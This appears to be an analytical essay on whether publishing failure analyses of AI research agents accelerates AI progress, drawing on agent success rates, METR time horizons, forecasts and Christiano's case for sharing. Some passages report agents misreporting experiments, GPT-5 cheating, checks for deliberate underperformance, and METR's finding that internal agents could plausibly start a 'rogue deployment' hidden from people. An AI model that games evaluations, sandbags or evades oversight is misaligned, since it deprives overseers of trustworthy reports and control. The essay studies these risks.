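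These percentages don't rank the agents' weaknesses reliably, because researchers choose what to delegate. They may hand over routine monitoring but only the most stubborn problems with serving code. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. But The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks had changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success rates also don't show why agents fail. OpenAI can look for the causes in the logs, but outsiders can't.

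Anthropic published similar figures in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. Its coding agent's success rate on the most open-ended tasks had reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A copy of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent had clearly done the job without needing corrections.

Anthropic had also used its own records to test models' research judgment. It picked 129 moments when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview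 won 64% in April 2026. This doesn't mean that the models have better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the company had deliberately picked poor human choices. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic acknowledged in the same essay that Claude was still much weaker at choosing goals, and that people were better at recognizing when an approach is a dead end. Kirgis and colleagues published much the same diagnosis two months later. Anthropic therefore already knew the main finding of the shadow evaluations and had a way to measure part of the problem.

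Developers also find and publish fixes. OpenAI reported that two API settings had improved GPT-5.6's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games. One setting retains the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condenses the record as it grows. Both affect an agent's memory over long runs, which Kirgis and colleagues blamed for forgotten instructions.

A laboratory could still miss some failures because its researchers usually step in when an agent goes wrong. After ten minutes, they may correct a mistake that would have ruined a six-day project. The shadow evaluations show what happens when nobody steps in. Anthropic has also run agents with very little supervision, to study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a model trained on correct answers,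 while two researchers recovered about 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so that project gives little evidence of how agents behave without a score.

A measure based on corrections also misses any flaw that the user doesn't notice. Fei and colleagues often found that agents left known flaws in their work. If a busy researcher accepts such work, the session may count as a success. Reviewers who have spent months on the same question are more likely to catch the flaws.

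Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this the laboratories test for in private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the company's own AI research tests and a survey of how staff use its models. Those tests might include long, open-ended projects with expert reviewers, in which case Anthropic would have little to learn from the shadow evaluations.

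### Automated diagnosis

Developers can increasingly find faults without a person reading the logs. Kirgis and colleagues list two systems that improve agents by trial and error. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and selects which to keep by their scores on two programming benchmarks. AIDE2 changes the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps the changes that improve the scores. Such a system can keep a useful change even if nobody knows why it helped.

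In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that also looks for explanations. They argue that earlier agents get stuck because they record which code they tried and how it scored, but not why the task is hard. Their agent first runs small diagnostic programs to measure processing time and memory use, then extrapolates the results to the full dataset. This can reveal in advance that a job will run out of memory, as the InnovatorBench training job did. The agent then lists the problems that are probably limiting performance, searches the literature for solutions, and gives each solution a confidence score between 0 and 1.

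It tests one change at a time, and another agent checks that nothing else has changed unless it had to. If the result improves by the predicted amount, the agent keeps the change and becomes more confident in it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version and becomes less confident. To decide what to try next, it uses this rule:

priority = confidence in the solution / (previous attempts on the same problem + 1)

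If the agent has already made three attempts on one problem, another solution to that problem with a confidence of 0.8 has a priority of 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. A solution to an untouched problem with a confidence of 0.3 has a priority of 0.3, so the agent tries that first. The rule counters the habit of persisting with one approach, and each test is a small ablation that the agent designs and runs itself.

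On the full MLE-bench, the agent won medals in 70.7% of runs within 24 hours, equal to the best reported result, and in 76.0% within 48 hours. But it has a score to work with, and the problems on its list are mostly problems with the task rather than with the agent. Nothing in this loop is designed to detect whether the agent tends to draw broad conclusions from weak experiments. People also made the diagnosis that led to the design.

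Companies already rely on automated diagnosis for ordinary engineering. The Rundown AI mentions a case at Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

All this probably makes written diagnoses less valuable and raw logs more valuable. Where a score takes little time or money to compute, a developer can have software test dozens of repairs overnight instead of waiting for someone to publish an explanation. Software can also search more logs than any team of people could read, and the *Meta-Harness* experiment suggests that it can make good use of them. But logs from a developer's own current agent will usually be more useful than logs from someone else's old one. Published logs are most useful to developers who can't afford many runs.

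Human judgments of the results are harder to replace. Kirgis and colleagues released their expert reviews and survey responses along with the agents' code and logs, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one project because the original paper was not yet public. A developer could use the reviews to check whether an automated reviewer agrees with experts, which is impossible with unreviewed logs alone. Two reviewed projects are far too few for training, but a few hundred might be very useful.

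### Who gains the most

Leading laboratories probably learn the least from published diagnoses, since they have the most data of their own. They also try to keep that data from competitors. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It gave a UK parliamentary committee the same reason for withholding the unredacted report, according to a letter from the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

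Anthropic has commercial reasons to say this, and the redacted passages may concern training methods or unreleased models rather than failures. But the company acts as though rivals would benefit from knowing more about how it uses AI in research. Developers without that knowledge have more reason to read public failure reports.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be well placed to use the reports. They train their own models, so they can try to use training to correct poor judgment or a tendency to stop too early. Developers with fewer researchers using agents every day would also have fewer failures of their own to study.

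Academic groups and start-ups mostly build scaffolds around other companies' models. Because they can't retrain those models, they can do little with a report that agents lack judgment, but they can quickly fix a specific fault in memory, scoring or job control. They also save the most money by using other people's experiments. A small group could not easily repeat the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues analyzed, or find experts to review a week of an agent's work.

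If the concern is how fast the most capable systems improve, help for smaller developers matters less than help for the leaders. Helping smaller developers still matters somewhat, because a better scaffold can make a leading company's model more useful, and the company can copy any improvement the scaffold's builders publish. The groups also overlap, as with Pro² Agent, which came from researchers at Google and Johns Hopkins University.

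That paper contains some of the best available evidence on whether developers use published diagnoses and logs. Chen and colleagues cite both of the Meta papers on bottlenecks in MLE-bench agents. Like AIRA2, their agent gets its scores from a separate service and never sees the correct answers. But they say this is to stop leaks and keep agents from manipulating their own grades, while the Meta team was mainly worried about unreliable scores. Chen and colleagues may have borrowed the idea or arrived at it independently.

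The same researchers did use another group's logs. Counting from the published logs of MARS, they found that it typically tries more than 70 versions of its code, whereas their own agent reached medal level on challenging tasks within five rounds of experiments. The count supports their argument that agents waste effort on small code changes. This was a modest use of the logs, and they could have made the same argument by running MARS themselves.

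Evidence about the leading companies could come from system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. If a system card cited a failure report as the reason for a change in training, that would be strong evidence of a roadmap effect. A missing citation would show very little, because a company could easily omit the outside paper that prompted a fix. Kirgis and colleagues point out a similar omission by OpenAI, which advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, Luna, and said it had saved researchers multiple weeks, yet never mentioned it in the 81-page system card.

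### Logs as training material

A developer can also train on published logs without reading any diagnosis. ResearchGym records the state of the agent's files, each command or edit, and everything the system returns. Garikaparthi and colleagues say such records can help to diagnose failures and to create synthetic training data for long tasks, and they have released the logs along with the code.

The simplest method is imitation, where a model learns to predict the agent's next action at each point in a good run. ResearchGym has few good runs. A developer could extract useful stretches from the failed runs, such as the hours in which an agent found and fixed a numerical instability, but would need a reliable way to identify them.

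Failed runs can also be useful if somebody marks where they went wrong. A model can learn to recognize the bad step, or a stronger model can supply a better one. Harness-R1 learned to write scaffold patches from failed runs, though on tasks much simpler than research. Labeling is the difficult part, given how often the models in *ReCast* disagreed.

A few dozen logs from GPT-5 and other 2025 models are probably almost useless to a leading laboratory, whose own researchers produce more in a day, with newer models and human corrections. The developer of a weaker open-weight model might gain more, because its model would be learning from a better one, but 35 runs on five tasks are still a very small dataset. Training on them could also raise a model's ResearchGym score simply because the model had already seen attempts at the same five problems.

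The released environment may be more useful than the logs, because developers can use it to produce as many new scored logs as they can afford. But the tasks are still too hard for most models to learn much from those scores.

### How much time a diagnosis might save

A rough calculation helps to show how counterfactual lead time translates into faster progress. The numbers here are purely illustrative.

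Suppose a diagnosis has a 30% chance of leading to a repair that works, and a 20% chance of describing a problem that a developer didn't already know about. Suppose also that the developer would have taken another 90 days to find the problem without the report, and that 10% of the developer's progress during those 90 days depends on having the repair.

expected gain = 0.30 × 0.20 × 90 days × 0.10 = 0.54 days

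If the diagnosis is new to the developer and the repair works, the developer gains 9 days, or 10% of 90. The chance of both is only 6%, so the expected gain is about half a day.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The ranges are guesses too.

| Input | Central value | Low to high | Expected gain (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the repair works | 30% | 10% to 60% | 0.18 to 1.08 |
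| Chance that the problem was not already known | 20% | 2% to 50% | 0.05 to 1.35 |
| Time until the developer would have found it | 90 days | 14 to 365 days | 0.08 to 2.19 |
| Share of progress that depends on the repair | 10% | 1% to 30% | 0.05 to 1.62 |

Doubling any input doubles the answer, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges matter most. On these guesses, the chance that the repair works matters least, and the other three inputs matter about equally. The expected gain ranges from 24 seconds, if all four inputs are at the low end, to about 33 days, if all four are at the high end.

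Most of AIRA2's repairs worked, but most of those in the shadow evaluations did not. This evidence comes from only a handful of papers, and researchers are more likely to publish repairs that worked, so the true success rate could be well below what the literature suggests.

The input that varies most between developers is whether they already knew about the failure. A leading laboratory might have only a 5% chance of being unaware of a common failure, and might find it within 30 days without the report. With the other inputs unchanged, its expected gain would be about an hour. A start-up with a 60% chance of being unaware, which would otherwise take 180 days to find the failure, would have an expected gain of more than three days.

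Nobody outside the companies has good data on how long developers would take to find these failures on their own. Public reports can show when an outsider first described a failure, but the company may have noticed it months earlier.

The share of progress is the hardest to measure, and 10% is probably too high for a single repair. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Even if it explained the whole increase, all AI assistance together would account for 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%, of the current pace. A repair responsible for 10% of progress would therefore have to supply about a fifth of AI's contribution. That seems implausible for a fix for misread logs, though a fix that worked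 for poor research judgment could account for more than 10%.

The formula also treats the inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. Developers would tend to notice the most easily repaired failures first, such as confusing processor time with elapsed time, so the failures that stay unnoticed for longer tend to be subtle and hard to fix. If a repair has only a 10% chance of working when the problem was previously unknown, the expected gain falls from 0.54 days to 0.18.

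In another respect, the formula's estimate is too low, because it gives no weight to reports of problems the developer already knew about. A public report can embarrass a company into fixing a fault it had been ignoring, or help an engineer argue for time to fix it. Early stopping has persisted, which suggests that developers sometimes lack a solution or a reason to hurry more than they lack information.

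The half-day gain is also for one diagnosis and one developer. Ten reports would not give ten times as much if several described the same failure, because a developer could learn something new about it only from the first.

A laboratory could replace some of these guesses by comparing the dates of public reports with the dates when its own staff first recorded the same problems. An assessor with access like METR's could make this comparison and publish the typical delay without revealing what the problems were.

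## What the reports give science and forecasting

Leading laboratories may learn little from published failure analyses, but most scientists, forecasters and policymakers don't have a large collection of agent logs. They mostly see scores, and a low score can mean either that a model is bad at research or that somebody set it up badly. A failure analysis can help them tell which. Failure analyses could also improve forecasts and safety decisions, although there is much less evidence that anyone has used them for that.

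### Whether a low score will last

In one test on buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this example to argue that evaluations can establish the least a model can do, but not the most.

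A failure analysis doesn't remove that problem, but it helps readers guess how soon a score will rise. If the logs are full of broken tool calls, a better scaffold will probably raise the score within weeks. If the agent uses its tools well and still runs experiments that can't answer the question, the score may stay low until a better model arrives.

In an early pilot of the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could not use the OpenClaw scaffold effectively, so they switched to Opus 4.8. If they had graded the pilot, this failure of the setup could easily have been mistaken for a failure of the model, and the results might have understated GPT-5.3 Codex's research ability.

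They had two reasons to think that OpenClaw was not to blame for the final papers. In an earlier project, a similar setup with the older Opus 4.6 had built and released an iPhone app by itself, so the scaffold could evidently support long, complicated work. The bug that reset the agents' sessions also affected one agent almost three times as often as the other, yet both papers failed in much the same way. An app is very different from a paper, and two runs are too few to rule out an effect of the bug. But both observations, together with the rerun in Codex, make the setup a less likely explanation.

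Evaluators can also use failure analysis to make scores more meaningful. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix what they call "spurious failures". They then run the model on about a thousand attempts at other tasks, and check for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens. Readers who trust METR to have done this work well benefit from it even if METR publishes only the score.

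### How failures changed between two models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is METR's main measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

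Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people between one second and 30 hours. They had skilled people do most of the tasks, ran each agent about eight times per task, and fitted this curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent completes half of the 40-minute tasks and 80% of the 8-minute tasks. Then β is about 0.86, and the agent should complete about 36% of the 80-minute tasks.

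The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, 39 minutes for o1 and 110 minutes for o3. Between 2019 and early 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

A model's time horizon is a single number that leaves out much about its performance. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something about particular tasks must have caused the consistent failures, but the horizon doesn't show what it was.

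Kwa and colleagues looked for such clues by reading 63 failed runs and assigning each to one category.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too soon | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The fall in repeated actions, from 12 to 2, is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models had been equally prone to this failure, a difference that large would occur only about once in 400 samples of this size. Kwa and colleagues take the fall as evidence that models have become better at adapting to their mistakes.

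However, the two models used different scaffolds. GPT-4's scaffold prompted it for one command at a time. o1's scaffold prompted it for six possible commands, including three that deliberately ignored the current plan, then had it rate all six and ran the one it rated highest. That scaffold could break a loop even if the model had not improved. Models that shared GPT-4's scaffold provide better evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, repeatedly failed to edit a file with one tool and then rewrote the whole file, while GPT-4 Turbo never recovered from a misplaced backslash.

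The table's figures are shares of failed runs, and o1 failed less often than GPT-4, so they don't show that o1 gave up twice as often. If o1 failed half as often overall, it abandoned about the same share of all its runs as GPT-4 did. Its failures also came from harder tasks, as Kwa and colleagues point out.

The researchers noticed a more general weakness on what they call "messier" tasks, where the agent gets no clear feedback or has to look for information. In one task, agents could read a local file explaining how to use a piece of software, but they typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error.

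A side experiment shows how much a score can depend on context. Three models tried to fix problems in METR's own code. The easiest problem for the code's maintainers was adding comments to ten files, which they did in less than five minutes. The models failed at it in about 30 attempts. A skilled outsider needed 93 minutes, which makes the models' failure much less surprising. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons probably correspond better to a newcomer's work on a project than to an experienced employee's.

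### Why longer tasks are harder

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by one of the coauthors of the time-horizon paper, suggests several explanations:

- Long tasks have less precise goals and require more judgment.
- They require specialized knowledge that models may lack.
- They involve more steps, each with a chance of a random error.
- They put models in situations unlike their training, and a model that sees its own mistakes may go on to make more.
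- They require the agent to manage time and computing power.

The essay considers a lack of specialized knowledge unlikely for METR's tasks, but possible for long projects in general.

Random error is a popular explanation for why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In its simplest version, the risk of a fatal error is the same for every minute of task length, so an agent that completes half of the two-hour tasks should complete a quarter of the four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons. The essay also reports that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. Random errors probably cause some failures, but these results fit better if some tasks are much harder for agents than others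 of the same length.

Each explanation implies a different forecast. Developers could reduce random errors, perhaps quickly, by having a scaffold check each step. Better judgment could take longer, because it is hard to score automatically. Poor time management may be harder to fix than it looks, since the agents in the shadow evaluations could check the clock at any time and still used their time badly.

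A score alone can't distinguish these explanations, but an evaluator could help do so by dividing a long task into short ones with clear goals and giving each to a fresh copy of the agent. If the agent still failed, it probably lacked knowledge or skill at one of the steps. If it succeeded, the original failure came from planning the work or staying reliable over a long run, and further runs could separate those two.

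### What experts expected of the shadow evaluations

The 12 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand also predicted how the agents would do. They worked in AI research, evaluation or policy, and knew the details of the scaffold but not the research questions. Eleven of them answered the questions about specific failures.

| Possible outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
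| A paper that earns at least a weak accept | 30% chance (median) | Reject and strong reject |
| A defensible or impressive answer, but not an acceptable paper | 60% chance (median) | Minor findings that interested reviewers |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected it | Small, weak experiments |
| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 | One scaffold bug needed a human fix |
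| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | The team found none |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 | Both papers exceeded the page limit |
| Lying about or misreporting an experiment | 4 of 11 | Five cases among helper agents, all corrected |
| A catastrophic action | 2 of 11 | None reported |

The two rejections should not have changed many minds. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that agents write an acceptable paper 10% or 50% of the time, so their forecast for the next paper is 30%. Two independent failures would lower that forecast to 19%. Someone more certain of the 30% would lower it less. The one collaborator who had given a 95% chance of success had much more reason to reconsider.

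The diagnosis was also largely expected. Before the experiment, seven of the 12 had named creativity and judgment as the most likely cause of failure, and only one had named poor execution.

The agents' engineering was the bigger surprise, because it was better than expected. Someone who saw only the review scores would have missed this. The respondents weren't entirely wrong about unresolvable errors, given the OpenClaw bug. They may have been thinking of older agents, although Kwa and colleagues had reported 15 months earlier that loops of failed actions had become rare in o1. They may also have reasoned that an agent has far more chances to get stuck in a six-day run.

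Some of the other results depend on how terms are defined. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their account more convincing. But David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, thought its results came from "post hoc choices", such as hand-picked traits. A stricter judge might have counted that as selective reporting.

### Use in forecasts

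Kwa and colleagues used a failure analysis to test their own forecast. They had noticed in the logs that agents did worse on messy tasks, so they rated their longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the situation was novel, resources were limited or the environment changed by itself. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But the models had improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on the others, so this weakness gave little reason to expect slower progress.

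Forecasts depend much more on how fast agents improve than on the size of a weakness. Going from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one working month (167 hours) takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If agents' true horizon on real work is half as long as the tests suggest, they reach one month 0.6 years later. If each doubling takes twice as long, they reach it 4.8 years later. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast a failure is becoming rarer, which a single failure analysis can't show.

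This distinction also helps interpret a recent criticism of time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from METR's work with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own employees' tasks. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, it would delay a forecast by less than two years. Naam reports that the gap is growing, which would matter more, but the growth in OpenAI's case covers only June to October, and the mix of delegated tasks may have changed.

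The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, has used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing an automated coder would require. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The group's model did so at the time of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for such an AI from late 2029 to mid-2028.

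By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. They explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A failure analysis could have helped with that problem by identifying what agents with long horizons still can't do in an engineer's job.

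In November, the group sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their biggest single source was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models. The summary of their methods lists several extrapolations and an adjusted version of their model, none of which takes a failure analysis as an input.

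The shadow evaluations could have been relevant to the adjusted model. To fit METR's estimate, the typical run of that model assumes that by September 2026 AI already matched the median human researcher in research taste, or skill at choosing what to try. Agents in the shadow evaluations showed poor judgment only a month earlier. This doesn't disprove the assumption, because Kirgis and colleagues did not compare the agents with a median researcher, and companies may have better private models. But a larger study with human participants could test the assumption directly.

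METR's estimate also provides little evidence about judgment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

METR has since begun to test judgment itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results are useful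 to forecasters because they point to the same weakness as the shadow evaluations but come from a different team using different tasks.

### Use in safety decisions

Several AI companies have safety frameworks that require stronger precautions when a model reaches certain capability thresholds. Barnett and Thiergart explain that these frameworks depend on a safety buffer, in which the company tests for weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, so that it has time to prepare. As of 2024, Google DeepMind's framework discussed this buffer explicitly, as had Anthropic's first framework, and OpenAI's relied on it implicitly.

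A failure analysis can give a better warning than a pass-or-fail result. A company that knew only that an agent's papers were terrible might think automated research was far away. If it also knew that the agent had done all the engineering, it would have more reason to prepare.

A safety team could easily misread a list of failures by treating them as independent. Suppose an agent has five weaknesses, each with a 50% chance of disappearing within a year. The chance that all five disappear is about 3% if they are independent, but 50% if they have the same cause. Several of the failures in the shadow evaluations could share a cause, though the coauthors disagree about what it is. Barnett and Thiergart similarly warn that a single improvement could produce the warning signs and the dangerous ability at the same time.

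METR used log analysis in its safety assessment of GPT-5. Before OpenAI released the model, METR had an AI review the reasoning GPT-5 produced during tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be failing on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. METR needed to check for both before it could interpret the scores, because deliberate failure would make them understate the model's ability and cheating would inflate them.

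This case is better evidence for analyzing logs than for publishing a detailed diagnosis. METR could do its analysis before the public had access to the model, and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions increased METR's confidence. The analysis is also a risk assessment, which a company can read without changing its plans.

### False reassurance

Both scores and failure analyses age quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecast already looked much too conservative.

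The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, which equals about two years of progress at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise, and later warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a test can no longer separate the best models, an account of what they still do badly becomes more valuable, though newer models may have overtaken the one it describes by the time it is published.

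The analysts' expectations are another reason for caution. Some of the core team behind the shadow evaluations are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced which papers they chose, how they designed the test and which failures they noticed in the logs. They invited people who disagree with them to collaborate on follow-up studies.

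The most important doubt, which Kirgis and colleagues raise themselves, is whether faster AI progress depends on open-ended research at all. They don't know how much frontier development relies on it, as opposed to improving a known score step by step. They still think the question matters, partly because Anthropic cites its agents' success on "open-ended" tasks as evidence of progress toward AI that improves itself.

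AI could speed up research while remaining bad at judgment. Suppose judgment takes up half of researchers' time, and AI does the other half ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Real progress also depends on computing power, and Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. But the example shows why failed papers in August don't contradict METR's finding of faster progress in November.

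By the same calculation, research can never go more than twice as fast if judgment takes half the time and AI can't help with it, however quickly agents do the rest. Evidence that agents' judgment remains poor should therefore affect forecasts of explosive progress much more than estimates of the current pace.

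## Whether to publish, and in how much detail

ARC Evals, now called METR, redacted its own report for fear of helping to advance agents. In that report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. They left out the complete logs and the more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. The group explained in *managing risks of our own work* that it would have preferred to release more, because its best guess was that a fuller report would reduce risk overall. But some people who had read a draft had significant concerns, so it chose caution for the time being.

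### Christiano's case for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, written at the group's request, Paul Christiano (2023) argued for releasing more. At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, the parent organization of ARC Evals, but he wrote only for himself. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks and results, discuss agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even reveal small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. These categories cover nearly everything in a failure analysis.

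Christiano's main premise is that people take better precautions when they know what AI can do. A company that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful company can make mistakes if it wrongly believes, for example, that its model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce risk, mainly the risk that AI systems take control from people, by tens of percent.

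He also argued that outsiders learn more from this information than developers do. People who work with language models every day already have a good intuition for them, and the people pushing hardest for progress are the least affected by a new report. Useful ideas also tend to occur to more than one person. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently tried having the model write out its reasoning before answering.

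Another argument is that finding an improvement to agents early speeds up progress now but leaves fewer improvements to find later. In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in agents built from those models, many cheap improvements would be left for someone to find once investment rose. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

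He thought later days were more valuable, because safety researchers will be able to study more dangerous systems and governments will take them more seriously. On this view, speeding up agents is worthwhile if

share of a day returned × value of a later day > value of a day now

If each day lost now returns half a day later, faster progress on agents is a net benefit only if a later day is worth more than twice as much as a day now. Christiano guessed that a later day was worth about twice as much for technical safety work, often more, and his guess for policy was higher. He was therefore ambivalent about faster progress on agents and did not consider it very harmful.

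Finally, he expected agents to be a fairly safe kind of AI. The agents he had in mind break a task into steps that people understand, and at each step a language model does roughly what a person would approve of. Better agents would also let developers reach the same level of ability with weaker models, which he thought were less likely to deceive anyone.

Christiano made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about AI capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He thought most of the acceleration would come from extra interest and investment, and little from researchers working more effectively. The roadmap effect is a case of researchers working more effectively, so it falls in the smaller part.

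### How the premises have held up

The prediction about understandable steps now looks the least accurate. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, objected at the time that the fastest way to build agents was probably to train them end to end on complicated tasks, rewarding the outcome and leaving the steps to the model. He thought the results would be hard to audit. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference.

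Developers have since relied on it heavily. One reply to *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), an essay criticizing METR's time-horizon work, attributes the rise in time horizons to scale and to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Steps designed by people have also turned out to matter less than he expected. AIRA2, for example, did at least as well when its agents chose their own steps as when they followed fixed prompts.

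Christiano also thought agents might become as useful as people before they did any serious reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the score is computed. But METR caught many cases of cheating by GPT-5, whose time horizon was only a little over two hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

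Christiano was right that agents would do much of their work in readable language. Failure analyses rely on this, because a log is useful only if someone can follow what the agent was trying to do. The case for sharing doesn't depend on the premise about safe agents. He wrote in the discussion of his essay that it was enough to think public understanding was valuable, and his estimate of 5 to 10 didn't include any special benefit from agents.

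The timing argument has become weaker, even on its own assumptions. If every kind of AI progress speeds up by a day, powerful AI arrives a day sooner and none of that day is returned later, so the average share returned is zero. Christiano expected neglected areas to be above that average and heavily funded areas below it. Agents may have been neglected in 2023, but they are now among the leading companies' main products, so their share is probably well below half. If it is 0.1, a later day has to be worth ten times as much as a day now for the speedup to break even. Agents also already do much of the work at AI companies, so a day now is closer to what Christiano meant by a later day.

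Open-ended research could still be an exception. Developers may have put little effort into it because progress is hard to score. If so, early repairs might use up gains that would otherwise come at a more dangerous time. But there was little sign of easy gains in the shadow evaluations, since none of the attempted repairs fixed the main failures.

The claim that outsiders learn the most is more plausible for failure analyses than for scores. *Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that METR's time-horizon graph has been more useful to AI companies and investors than to the public. It quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who in January 2026 called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". Its author contributed a task to METR's collection and is now less proud of that work. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the prediction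 that the number of transistors on a chip would grow steadily. Semiconductor companies treated it as a schedule because any that fell behind would lose to competitors.

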